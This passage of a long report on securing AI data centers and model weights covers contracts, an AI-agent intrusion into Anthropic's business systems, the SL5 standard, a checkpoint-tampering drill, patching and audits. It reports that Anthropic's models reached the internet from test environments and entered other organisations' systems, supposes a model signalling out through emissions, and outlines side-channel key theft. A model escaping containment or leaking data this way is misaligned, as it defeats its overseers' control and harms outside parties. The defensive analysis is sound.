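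Audit rights are hard to accommodate in a shared building. If 40 tenants each send inspectors for two days a year, the operator has to escort visitors past other tenants' machines on up to 80 days. An independent auditor can inspect once and report to all the tenants. Tenants should keep the right to send their own experts after a serious incident, and the operator should have to preserve logs and failed parts until they arrive.

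Contracts should define security duties specifically enough to check. An auditor can test whether a supplier met a requirement to "install critical firmware fixes within seven days", whereas the parties may argue after a theft about what "reasonable security" required. The same duties should apply to subcontractors. The contract should also state who must delete the data, and prove it was deleted, when the tenant leaves.

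Compensation is a poor substitute for these terms. Providers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a tenant that pays $100 million a year and loses model weights worth $5 billion would recover at most about 2% of the loss.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages, according to Abdullahi (2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

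Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its model, Claude. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed off the access the same day.

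Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research.

Anthropic's account suggests that the barriers between its office software and its models held, but an attacker could still use what the agents found. Salary records and job offers might help a spy choose an employee to bribe, and staff sometimes paste passwords into messages. Vendor checks therefore have to cover office software as well as pumps and servers. An operator can list every outside service connected to its accounts, record what each can read, and remove the ones nobody uses. It should also practise cutting off one of the remaining services without stopping work.

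## Defending the most valuable models against states

Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's office software in less than a day. An intelligence service could spend years on the same company, and could bribe a technician or tamper with a shipment of servers as well as hack. The measures in the earlier sections make such an attack harder but probably would not stop it. Stopping it may require shielded buildings, almost no outside connections and slower research, and experts disagree about whether the added security would justify these measures.

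### Why ordinary good practice fails

Ordinary security deals mostly with known threats. Staff install updates, replace weak passwords and watch for familiar kinds of attack. A state can also exploit flaws that nobody else has discovered, so no update exists to fix them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists more than 30 ways to attack an AI system, including blackmail, spies who apply for jobs, and armed break-ins.

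The attacker needs only one of these routes to work. Suppose a site blocks each route 95% of the time and a state tries 30 of them. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. To cut that to 10%, the site would have to block each route about 99.65% of the time.

Disconnecting computers from the internet helps, but a determined state can get around that. The malicious program Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection. It reportedly cost about a billion dollars, according to Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. IAPS notes that foreign states often break into high-security government systems, and that Chinese groups have stayed hidden in important US networks for months or years.

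Some of the simpler routes may still be open to states. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers at roughly SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Reaching a model is much easier than copying its weights, but a spy trying to copy them could also start with a contractor's access.

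### What to decide before construction

Defending against states depends partly on choices that are very expensive to change once the building is finished, unlike a firewall rule, which an operator can change in an afternoon.

| Decision | Why it is hard to change later |
|---|---|
| Location and distance to the fence | The operator cannot move the building away from a neighbor with an antenna |
| Which rooms will hold weights | Their walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, and adding it later means emptying the room |
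| Where pipes, cables and air ducts enter | Each opening needs its own seal or filter |
| How many sites will share a training run | If the weights must stay in one building, that building needs enough power for the whole run |
| Which security features the chips need | The maker must include them before it finalises the design, years before delivery |
| Who will work there | Thorough vetting takes time, and some staff may not pass |

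### The first SL5 standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, published a draft standard for protection at this level, version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group's technical side has about 100 members from AI developers, government and data center companies. Senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

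The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A developer would prepare its buildings, chips and staff in advance but work normally until the switch. The main intended user is a developer close to fully automating AI research. Its best models might be worth more used internally than sold as a service, so it could accept a network with no outside connections.

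The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, with 43 controls from ten of the catalogue's families.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Outside data waits in a separate area until it passes screening |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Accelerators prove their identity before exchanging data |
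| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Every entrance has a booth with two interlocking doors |
| Program management | 1 | Security, personnel and legal staff look for insider threats together |
| Personnel security | 3 | Every job has one of five sensitivity levels |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts with chip makers specify security features |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Staff X-ray critical hardware before using it |
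| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware limits the speed of outbound data |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Accelerators reject firmware without the maker's signature |

These 43 measures are only the ones that take longest to prepare. A site that met them all would still need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines to reach SL5.

In this design, everything involved in developing the model runs on an isolated network inside shielded rooms called Red Zones. Within that network, smaller areas called Weight Enclaves contain the weights and the machines that use them directly. Researchers do most of their work in the Red Zones but outside the enclaves.

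### Four of the controls

Under SC-7(10), hardware at the edge of each enclave enforces the limit on outbound traffic. Thiergart and colleagues do not give a figure for this limit because it depends on the size of the model. Staff can reduce the traffic by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. If the model writes nine words of reasoning for each word of the answer, this cuts the traffic by 90%.

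The same control makes it hard to train across several sites. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and enclaves may not connect directly over a network, so large transfers travel on encrypted drives. Two sites training together might normally exchange corrections every 20 seconds, but a daily courier would limit them to one exchange a day. The task force accepts that such training may be infeasible and has asked for ideas.

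SC-29 requires the other traffic between SL5 buildings to pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different maker. A spy who finds a flaw in one device must still get past the other. But the link stops if either device fails. If each works 99.9% of the time, expected downtime doubles from about 9 hours a year to about 18. The task force is also unsure whether two devices can protect a long-distance link from a state.

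CM-7(5) allows only tested and signed software inside an enclave, so a researcher cannot type and run a few lines of code there. An attacker who controls the server could still run permitted operations in an order that leaks data. One remedy is firmware that accepts only approved sequences. Another is to merge many small operations into larger ones that staff can check as a whole.

SC-49 requires each accelerator to keep the server's main processor out of its protected memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on the main processor for this protection, and the TEE.fail attack showed that such reliance can be risky. No accelerator on sale seems to meet all the task force's requirements, so a buyer who wants one that does by 2029 must soon persuade a chip maker to build it.

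The standard has two weaknesses that better hardware would not fix. It requires operators to screen outside data for hidden attacks on their models, but nobody knows how to do this reliably against a skilled attacker. It also lets a company's own security chief certify the building, whereas a government authority approves rooms for classified information. The task force lists both as open questions.

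### RAND's standard for SL3

Far more sites need protection from criminals and insiders than from a state's top-priority operations. RAND has a standard for SL3 but does not seem to have released the text, and almost nothing else about it is public. Jair Aguirre of RAND was due to present it at NIST's July workshop, but the agenda lists only the talk's title.

A published version could help even companies that already meet SL3. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, argues that a company cannot currently prove its security level even if it wants to. Each company may therefore suspect its rivals of underinvesting in security and hesitate to spend more. Such suspicions would be easier to confirm or dispel if auditors could check each company's security against a common text of SL3.

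### Secure inference data centers

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether inference could continue at all under SL5. RAND's August 2026 design for buildings that only run finished models suggests that it can, if users accept strict limits.

RAND divides the system into separate parts, so that an intruder in one does not automatically gain access to the others. Some of these parts are connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A diode can be as simple as an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, which makes it physically impossible to send anything back. A user's question could enter through one diode and the answer could leave through another. The outgoing diode would still carry stolen weights if someone got them that far, so the system also has to control what may leave and how fast.

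The rules for passing data between the parts are critical, so RAND wants engineers to prove mathematically that they work. Ordinary testing covers only some of the possible inputs. A 64-bit message has about 18 quintillion possible values, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 585 years to try them all. A proof covers every value, but it shows only that the design matches its written specification, which may contain a mistake. Proofs are also laborious, which is one reason to keep the critical parts small and remove unneeded features.

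RAND concludes that operators could build such a site now with proven technology, and recommends starting detailed design and prototypes. But the software would be fixed, so users could not install a new tool when they needed one. With so few connections, the model could not browse the web or work in their email. An emergency agency that wants to analyse its own files might accept these limits, but few commercial customers would.

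### Signals that leak out

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves, and its power consumption changes slightly with the data it processes. A spy can exploit this to steal an encryption key:

1. The spy puts an antenna near the chip, or a sensor on its power supply, and records the signal while the chip encrypts many messages.
2. For one small piece of the key, the spy calculates what the signal should look like for each possible value.
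3. The value that best matches the recordings is probably correct.
4. The spy repeats this for the next piece.

A spy can work out a 256-bit key in 32 pieces of eight bits. Each piece has 256 possible values, so the spy compares about 8,000 predictions instead of trying 2²⁵⁶ keys. Keys are a better target than weights because they are short. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a key would take a quarter of a second. The spy could then use the key to decrypt a stolen copy of the weights.

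IAPS considers today's AI hardware poorly defended against these attacks. It says outside researchers struggle to study the hardware because makers keep the designs secret. There is little public evidence on how well the attacks work in a hall with thousands of accelerators, where each chip's signal mixes with many others.

The main defence is a metal enclosure. Thiergart and colleagues ask for shielded rooms, and for shielded racks around the machines that process the most valuable models. The racks must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. In open space, a listener would have to be 100,000 times farther away for the signals to weaken as much.

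A small gap can undo much of the shielding. At 10 gigahertz, radio waves are 3 centimeters long and can escape through openings smaller than that. Yet an AI rack needs openings for thick power cables and for pipes that can remove the heat from 227 kW of computing. Power lines also need filters because they can carry signals out. The task force has not decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, and it is developing a separate shielding overlay for AI sites.

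Shielding may also help against the AI itself. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an advanced model might deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages out of the building, though they cite no case of this.

### Research ideas

Physical security cannot stop an employee from describing a training method to someone outside work. These methods are valuable because they reduce the computing power a model needs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of methods could build the same model with about an eighth of the computing power.

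Their report, also from RAND, sets out a separate security scale for research ideas, from ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker as the scale for weights. It identifies 44 ways to steal ideas. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and other methods that don't involve hacking as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs.

| Level | Typical measures |
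|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security and normal industry practice |
| ISL3 | Labels for sensitive information, an insider-threat program, divided networks, supplier checks |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Shielded and isolated offices, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |

The main principle is compartmentalization: each person learns only what their own work requires. If 200 researchers know a complete method, a spy has to recruit only one of them, but at least ten if each knows only one of its ten parts. But researchers make progress by hearing about each other's work, and Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalization typical of government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

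A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses SL4 for weights and ISL2 for ideas because it thinks spies are more likely to target its weights. Giving weights the stronger protection is probably sensible for most developers, since weights can be kept in a few guarded rooms, while staff still know the ideas when they leave work. It makes less sense if a rival has plenty of chips and lacks only the method.

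### Is SL5 worth pursuing?

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who think that developers cannot protect their systems from capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage calls this view reasonable but argues that protection is sometimes worth the effort, especially for model weights.

*Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes RAND's 2024 report on how deeply specialists disagreed about defending against states. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. The essay also argues that security strong enough to stop states would greatly slow research, including AI safety research.

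Anthropic has moved away from unilaterally promising this kind of protection. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to commit the company to pause development if it could not implement the required safeguards in time. The company replaced that version in February (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if its rivals match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry name SL4, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

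Blockchain News reports that Anthropic cited a RAND finding that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. RAND's August design is compatible with that finding, because securing a sealed building for inference is much easier than securing a company that trains new models every few months. Government help could include background checks that private employers cannot legally make. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that government involvement is probably necessary but warns that it brings its own risks.

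Estimates of the time and money required differ a good deal.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch |
| Nevo | Two to three years for a national program; tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Possibly five years of research, and massive investment |
| *Implications of the AI security gap* | At least several years before companies meet even a reduced version |
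| RAND | Possible now, for inference only |

None of these comes from a finished site. RAND's estimate is the most optimistic partly because its design leaves out the hardest work.

The developer's own losses from theft may not justify the expense of SL5. Suppose SL5 adds 10% to the cost of a one-gigawatt site, which is $4.4 billion at Epoch AI's average price, or $880 million a year over five years. If the weights are worth $5 billion, as in the sample register, and SL5 prevented every theft, it would pay for itself only if the chance of theft without it was at least about 18% a year. The financial case for SL5 therefore depends on whether a model might be worth many times more, as one that could automate AI research might be, and on the harm its theft could do to people far outside the company.

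SL5 also slows research. Suppose it slows a developer by 20%, or 2.4 months a year, and a theft would put a rival 12 months ahead of where it would otherwise be. SL5 then increases the developer's expected lead only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown, so both sides are relying on judgement.

Operators have a stronger case for preparing to defend against states than for switching to full defenses now. Emptying the hypothetical site for six months to shield its halls later would waste about $650 million of computing time. If shielding cost $100 million during construction, it would be worth buying if the chance of needing it were above about 15%. An operator could sensibly pay for the walls, the layout and a few vetted teams now, and put off the measures that slow research.

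Even then, a developer that waits for proof that its model needs SL5 could be exposed for six months. That may be too long, because the AI Security Institute's tests showed that models can become much better at hacking within eight months.

### Public money for research

Nevo expects companies to spend too little on security if left to themselves, partly because a hidden flaw that a foreign state plans to use in wartime does the developer no harm in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) conclude that the U.S. government should treat the security of leading developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

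IAPS more modestly proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, appoint two program managers, one for the security of AI hardware and one for its physical supply chain. Grants and prizes could support further work. The priorities would be signal leakage, tampered hardware and the theft of model weights.

Nevo proposes a national program led from the White House. It would fund software with mathematical proofs of security, adapt the military's anti-tamper technology for commercial chips and set up laboratories where specialists attack AI hardware. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would first build small pilot sites for inference. These could serve government users and house a model whose developer discovered after training that it was dangerous. Full-scale sites would follow, which the government would own and private partners would help run.

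Governments have a particularly good reason to fund research on leaking signals. The results would help every operator, so no single company has enough reason to pay for them, and a government could make access to the chip designs a condition of its contracts. Public funding for a pilot site is also fairly easy to justify, because agencies with secret data could use the site even if no developer ever adopted SL5. Spending tens of billions on full-scale sites is harder to justify before a pilot has worked. The sites might open with outdated cooling and chips, and taxpayers would be paying to protect the property of very rich companies.

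Nevo also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with undisclosed flaws, break-ins and deception, methods that commercial testers cannot match. A pilot site that withstood several such attacks would provide much better evidence about SL5 than the experts' opinions do now.

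## Incident response, exercises and audits

Even a well-defended site will have incidents, so the operator needs a response plan. Exercises and audits can show whether the plan and the defences work, but they often prove less than customers assume.

### The response sequence

Most response plans have six steps: detect, decide, contain, recover, report and learn. AI workloads change nearly all of them.

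Detecting an attack is harder at a training site than in an office because a training run can continue normally after someone tampers with the model. Containment is also more disruptive. Office staff can unplug one infected laptop while everyone else keeps working, but unplugging the servers that hold part of a model may stop thousands of other servers. An office can often recover by restoring last night's backup, while a training site has to find a checkpoint from before the tampering and repeat all the training done since. If a thief has copied the weights, recovery can't undo the loss.

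Companies lack common terms for events such as checkpoint manipulation, so two companies may report the same attack differently. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends a shared list of AI incident types, with a playbook for each. It also advises planning for slow recoveries and for intruders who stay hidden for a long time.

### An altered checkpoint, hour by hour

The hypothetical site with 50,000 accelerators writes a checkpoint to storage every half hour, and an hour of its computing is worth $150,000. One evening, an intruder who has stolen the training job's login replaces the 18:00 checkpoint with an altered version. The training job normally verifies a checkpoint's signature before loading it, but an engineer turned off that step a week earlier because it delayed restarts.

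| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 18:05 | | The intruder replaces the 18:00 checkpoint |
| 18:10 | | A short power cut erases the copies in the servers' memory |
| 19:10 | | The run restarts from the altered file |
| 02:10 | Detect | An evaluation job rejects the file's signature and alerts the staff on call |
| 02:25 | Detect | A second stored copy has the same fault, so a failing drive is unlikely |
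| 02:40 | Decide | The training engineer on call pauses the run but leaves the machines on |
| 03:00 | Contain | Staff make the storage read-only, cancel the stolen login and close the outbound gateways |
| 04:30 | Contain | Investigators copy the evidence |
| 07:00 | Recover | Staff reinstall software and firmware from trusted copies |
| 14:10 | Recover | They test the 17:30 checkpoint |
| 14:40 | Recover | The run resumes from it |

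The developer's on-call training engineer and on-call security engineer should each be able to pause the run without asking anyone. A pause wastes useful work only if nobody has tampered with the model, because the developer would discard any further training of an altered model. If the estimated chance of tampering is 50%, an hour's pause costs $75,000 on average, which is reasonable for denying an intruder another hour. Restarting should need approval from both the head of security and the head of training, since the training team will be under pressure to resume. The building's operator should cut the power only to protect people or equipment.

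Investigators need the altered file, the checkpoints around it and the model as it stood at the pause. They also need the logs from storage, the key system, the job scheduler and the BMCs, along with badge records and video. They should copy all this to a system that the site's administrators cannot change, and record who handles each item. Someone must also turn off the automatic deletion of old checkpoints. A week of half-hourly checkpoints of 14 terabytes each takes up 4.7 petabytes, so a site normally deletes most of them, perhaps including the last clean one.

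A valid signature does not prove that a checkpoint is clean. The training job signed whatever model it was training, so every checkpoint saved after 19:10 has one. Staff therefore find the newest checkpoint from before the intrusion, in this case the one from 17:30, and compare its checksum with a record kept on another system. They then load the 17:00 checkpoint, repeat the next half hour of training and compare the result with the 17:30 file bit by bit. This works only if the software is exactly repeatable and the training data is unaltered. If the results differ, staff have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

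Once the run resumes, it recreates the 18:00 checkpoint. Comparing it with the intruder's version shows exactly which weights changed, and the changes may reveal whether the intruder wanted to ruin the model or plant a hidden behaviour.

| Loss | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the altered model | 7.5 hours | $1.125 million |
| Repeating 17:30 to 18:00 | 0.5 hours | $0.075 million |
| Pause | 12 hours | $1.8 million |
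| Total | 20 hours | $3 million |

The legal time limits described in an earlier section start long before the investigation ends. If Australia's 12-hour limit applied from the first alarm, it would expire half an hour before the run resumed. The developer should also warn the operator under their contract as soon as it suspects an intruder, because the operator may have to check the building.

In the review afterwards, staff should ask whether the power cut was an accident, since the altered file would have done nothing if the run had kept restarting from memory. They should also require two people to approve turning off a signature check, and stop the training job's login from overwriting old files. The signature check alone would have prevented the 7.5 hours of wasted training.

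### Patching and the outages of November 2026

An intruder may have got that login through a flaw that a patch would have fixed. But patches can stop a service. Several large organisations had outages in one week of November 2026, and *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the causes given for each.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Link to flaws found by AI |
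|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Server upgrade, with a hidden defect in an earlier network fix | None established; Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Network malfunction | None established |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | None established |
| 16 November | United Airlines | System outage | None established |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update | None established |
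| 17 November | Marriott | Technical issue | None established |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |

In October, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, failed to restart after staff patched these flaws. The NSA attributed its outage to maintenance, which is consistent with Clayton's account because maintenance can include patching. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also mention limited outages elsewhere from the PHP work. The government said it had no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers caused them. A breach of an unclassified CIA system, which the press reported later that month, was a cyberattack.

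Waiting to install patches has become riskier too. Google reported that attackers use AI to work out which flaw a patch fixes and attack anyone who has not installed it. IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) describes a letter in which companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic called for faster repair of high-risk flaws but promised no money for it.

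A rough calculation can help an operator decide whether to install a patch immediately or test it first. Suppose a patch for the invented site's storage software has a 2% chance of stopping the run for six hours if staff install it today, and a 0.5% chance if they test it for a week. A six-hour stop costs $900,000, so testing saves $13,500 on average. The risk register lists the cost of tampering as $108 million, so waiting is the worse choice if the chance of such an attack during that week is above about one in 8,000. The chance could easily be higher than that for a flaw that outsiders can reach.

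The operator can also make a bad patch less harmful. At the failure rate assumed earlier, spare servers replace failed ones about 24 times a day, so staff can patch the spares first and see whether they cause trouble in the run. Storage and management systems are harder to patch safely because every server depends on them. Staff should patch one copy, restart it and confirm that it works before patching the next. The restart matters because the trouble Clayton described came when systems had to restart.

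The outages also prompted advice to executives. On 25 November the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure told chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test their response and recovery, according to *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* (Geller, 2026). CyberMaterial reports that JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy formed the group in February. One of these founders had an outage shortly before the group gave its November advice.

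Setting recovery priorities at an AI site means writing down the order in which staff will restore systems. Logins and keys come first because staff can't access storage without them. Storage, networks and job scheduling come next, followed by the accelerators. If the site does both training and inference, directors should decide in advance which one gets the working machines.

### Exercises

In a discussion drill, managers talk through an invented incident. It takes an afternoon and can expose missing phone numbers, conflicting assumptions and decisions that nobody is responsible for. Such a drill might have shown CME that it had no firm rule for moving its exchange to the backup site. But participants tend to assume that the equipment will work, so this kind of drill can't test whether a generator starts or a checkpoint loads.

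A failover test answers those questions by switching something off. Staff might cut the grid supply to one hall, or rebuild the training job from the off-site checkpoint. A four-hour test of the whole invented site would cost $600,000, so it makes sense to test before a hall opens or between training runs, and to test single racks at other times. A small test can miss problems that appear only at full scale, such as the rush of reconnecting servers in Amazon's October 2025 outage.

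Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* explains that, under CISA's guidance, operators should plan for a crisis in which phones, internet and vendors are unreliable and attackers may already be inside the control systems. The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm expects it to be hard to ignore after an incident. As a harder test based on this scenario, an operator could run a hall for a day without vendors' remote connections and see which jobs its own staff cannot do.

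Outside attack teams, or red teams, look for ways in that the operator has not thought of and test whether guards and monitoring staff notice the intrusion. A failed attack proves less than a successful one, because a site that a team can break into 20% of the time still has about an even chance of passing three tests in a row. The operator should therefore also give the team a login or badge, as if it had stolen one, and see how far it gets.

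AI makes some of these tests cheap. At the $168 median cost in the AI Security Institute's trial, a weekly attack by an AI model would cost less than $9,000 a year, plus the cost of staff to supervise it. Supervision is essential. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

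There seem to be no public figures on how often AI data centers run these exercises. SP 800-53 includes tests of response and recovery plans but lets each organization choose how often to hold them. FedRAMP has traditionally required a yearly penetration test. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the most important financial firms to undergo a realistic penetration test at least every three years, and the test can extend to their technology suppliers. A reasonable schedule for a large AI site might be a tabletop exercise every three months, a failover test of each critical system every year, and a human-led red-team exercise every year and after major changes.

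### Sharing information

An operator that finds an intruder can warn others through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The IT-ISAC, which Algeier runs, serves technology companies and includes the data center group mentioned earlier. Visner (2026) told Congress that the similar center for space systems gets most of its funding from members, and that its watch center combines reports from members, partners and public sources. The watch center labels its reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, which limits who may see them. Recipients must keep red information to themselves, but they may share amber information with their organisations and clients who need it, green with the wider community, and clear with anyone.

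In the checkpoint case, the developer could anonymously share the address the intruder used and how the intruder stole the login, and mark the information amber. Other companies could search their logs the same day, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal anything about the model.

Unlike an ISAC, the FBI can obtain records from other companies with a court order, and it may recognise the attacker from another case. A company can report an attack through the nearest FBI field office or the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Investigators' need to preserve evidence may conflict with the developer's need to get its 6,250 servers back. The two sides can agree beforehand which copies and logs would be enough evidence, so that a dispute doesn't delay the run.

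Sharing information works only if companies trust that it won't be used against them. The council that protected such conversations has been suspended. Montgomery's testimony from April describes a planned replacement called ANCHOR, which had made no visible progress since January.

### What audits prove

Customers rarely get to see an exercise, so they rely on auditors' reports and certificates. These documents answer different questions.

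| Document | What the auditor checks | Period | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | Whether the design of the controls is suitable | One date | Whether staff follow them |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether the controls worked, usually from samples | Often 3 to 12 months | The landlord, or a new GPU service |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Whether the company manages its security systematically | Three years, with yearly checks | Anything outside the scope the company chose |
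| FedRAMP authorisation | Federal security controls on a particular cloud service | Ongoing, with regular reports | Commercial services on other machines |
| Uptime Institute tier certificate | The design or the finished power and cooling systems | As designed or as built | Theft, hacking and later changes |

SOC 2 reports need the same scope check as ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, because a report may predate a new AI cluster. It can also leave out the landlord who controls the doors and cooling, in which case the customer needs the landlord's report too. A tier certificate for a data center's design doesn't prove that the builders followed that design.

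Even within an audit's scope, sampling can miss failures. Suppose the operator failed to cancel the badges of 2% of the people who left, and the auditor checks 25 departures. The sample has a 60% chance of including none of the failures. A program that compares every active badge with the payroll each night would find them all, provided the payroll is accurate.

Such continuous evidence is better for anything that changes daily, such as firmware versions, open accounts and missing patches. But the operator chooses what the program measures and could leave out an awkward group of machines. An auditor is useful for checking that the list of machines is complete and for judging what software can't, such as whether the person authorized to stop a run would dare to do it.

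*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which would standardise what an audit can conclude. It also calls for auditors to examine a developer's whole organisation, including its information security. This would help a customer who now has to work out what a certificate means for model weights. The proposal depends on having many more qualified auditors and someone to oversee them.

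Auditors who can see everything are themselves a security risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that a chief audit executive inside the company work with outside auditors and give them different levels of access. An outside auditor could then verify that the keys are kept separate from the weights without being able to use either.

### The auditors promised under the White House accord

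Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising to hire outside auditors. Mascellino describes the accord's four layers as internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everyone involved.

The companies later agreed to a deadline of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team, hiring the auditor and announcing a plan for technical controls, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. They also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

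Data center security does not appear to be part of the auditors' job. The controls they will assess concern what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and the risks they pose in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The published commitments do not mention guards, cooling, suppliers or the theft of model weights. However, companies must also keep their models from entering other systems in unintended ways. An auditor checking that would probably look at how the company isolates its test machines, which is part of a site's network security.

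The audits may also leave out rented buildings. Amazon, which controls the New Carlisle site where Anthropic's models run, did not sign the accord, so Anthropic's auditor could inspect that site only if Amazon agreed. A company that wants its audit to cover a rented site should require this in both the auditor's instructions and its contract with the operator before the first audit begins.

### Questions to put to an operator

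A customer can learn more by asking for specific records than by collecting certificates.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Do your certificates cover the machines we will use? | The scope statement, compared with the address and list of racks |
| Who can stop a training run at three in the morning? | The rota, the written authority and the record of a recent drill |
| When did you last restore a full checkpoint from another site? | The test log, with the time taken and the signature check |
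| What happens when a hall loses grid power or its cooling controller? | Temperatures and restart times from a test under full load |
| How much data could leave before anyone noticed? | The result of the last attempt to send out a dummy file |
| Which firmware do your BMCs run? | Today's inventory, plus a check of ten machines the customer picks |
| How quickly do you install urgent patches? | Release and installation dates for the last ten, including any delays |
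| Can people who have left still get in? | This month's comparison of badges and logins with staff lists |
| How fast do guards reach the racks? | Timed drills, measured from the first alarm |
| What would stop working if your main supplier or region failed? | The report of a test with those connections blocked |
| What was your worst incident in the past three years? | The review, with proof that staff completed the repairs |

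Some of this evidence would help an attacker, so an operator may reasonably show it on a screen in its own office instead of sending copies. It should be more willing to share dates and results than diagrams. If it refuses to share even dates and results, the customer can ask for an independent auditor to check the same records. An operator that admits a failed test and can show the repair is probably a safer choice than one that has never reported a failure, because the second may not have tested anything difficult.
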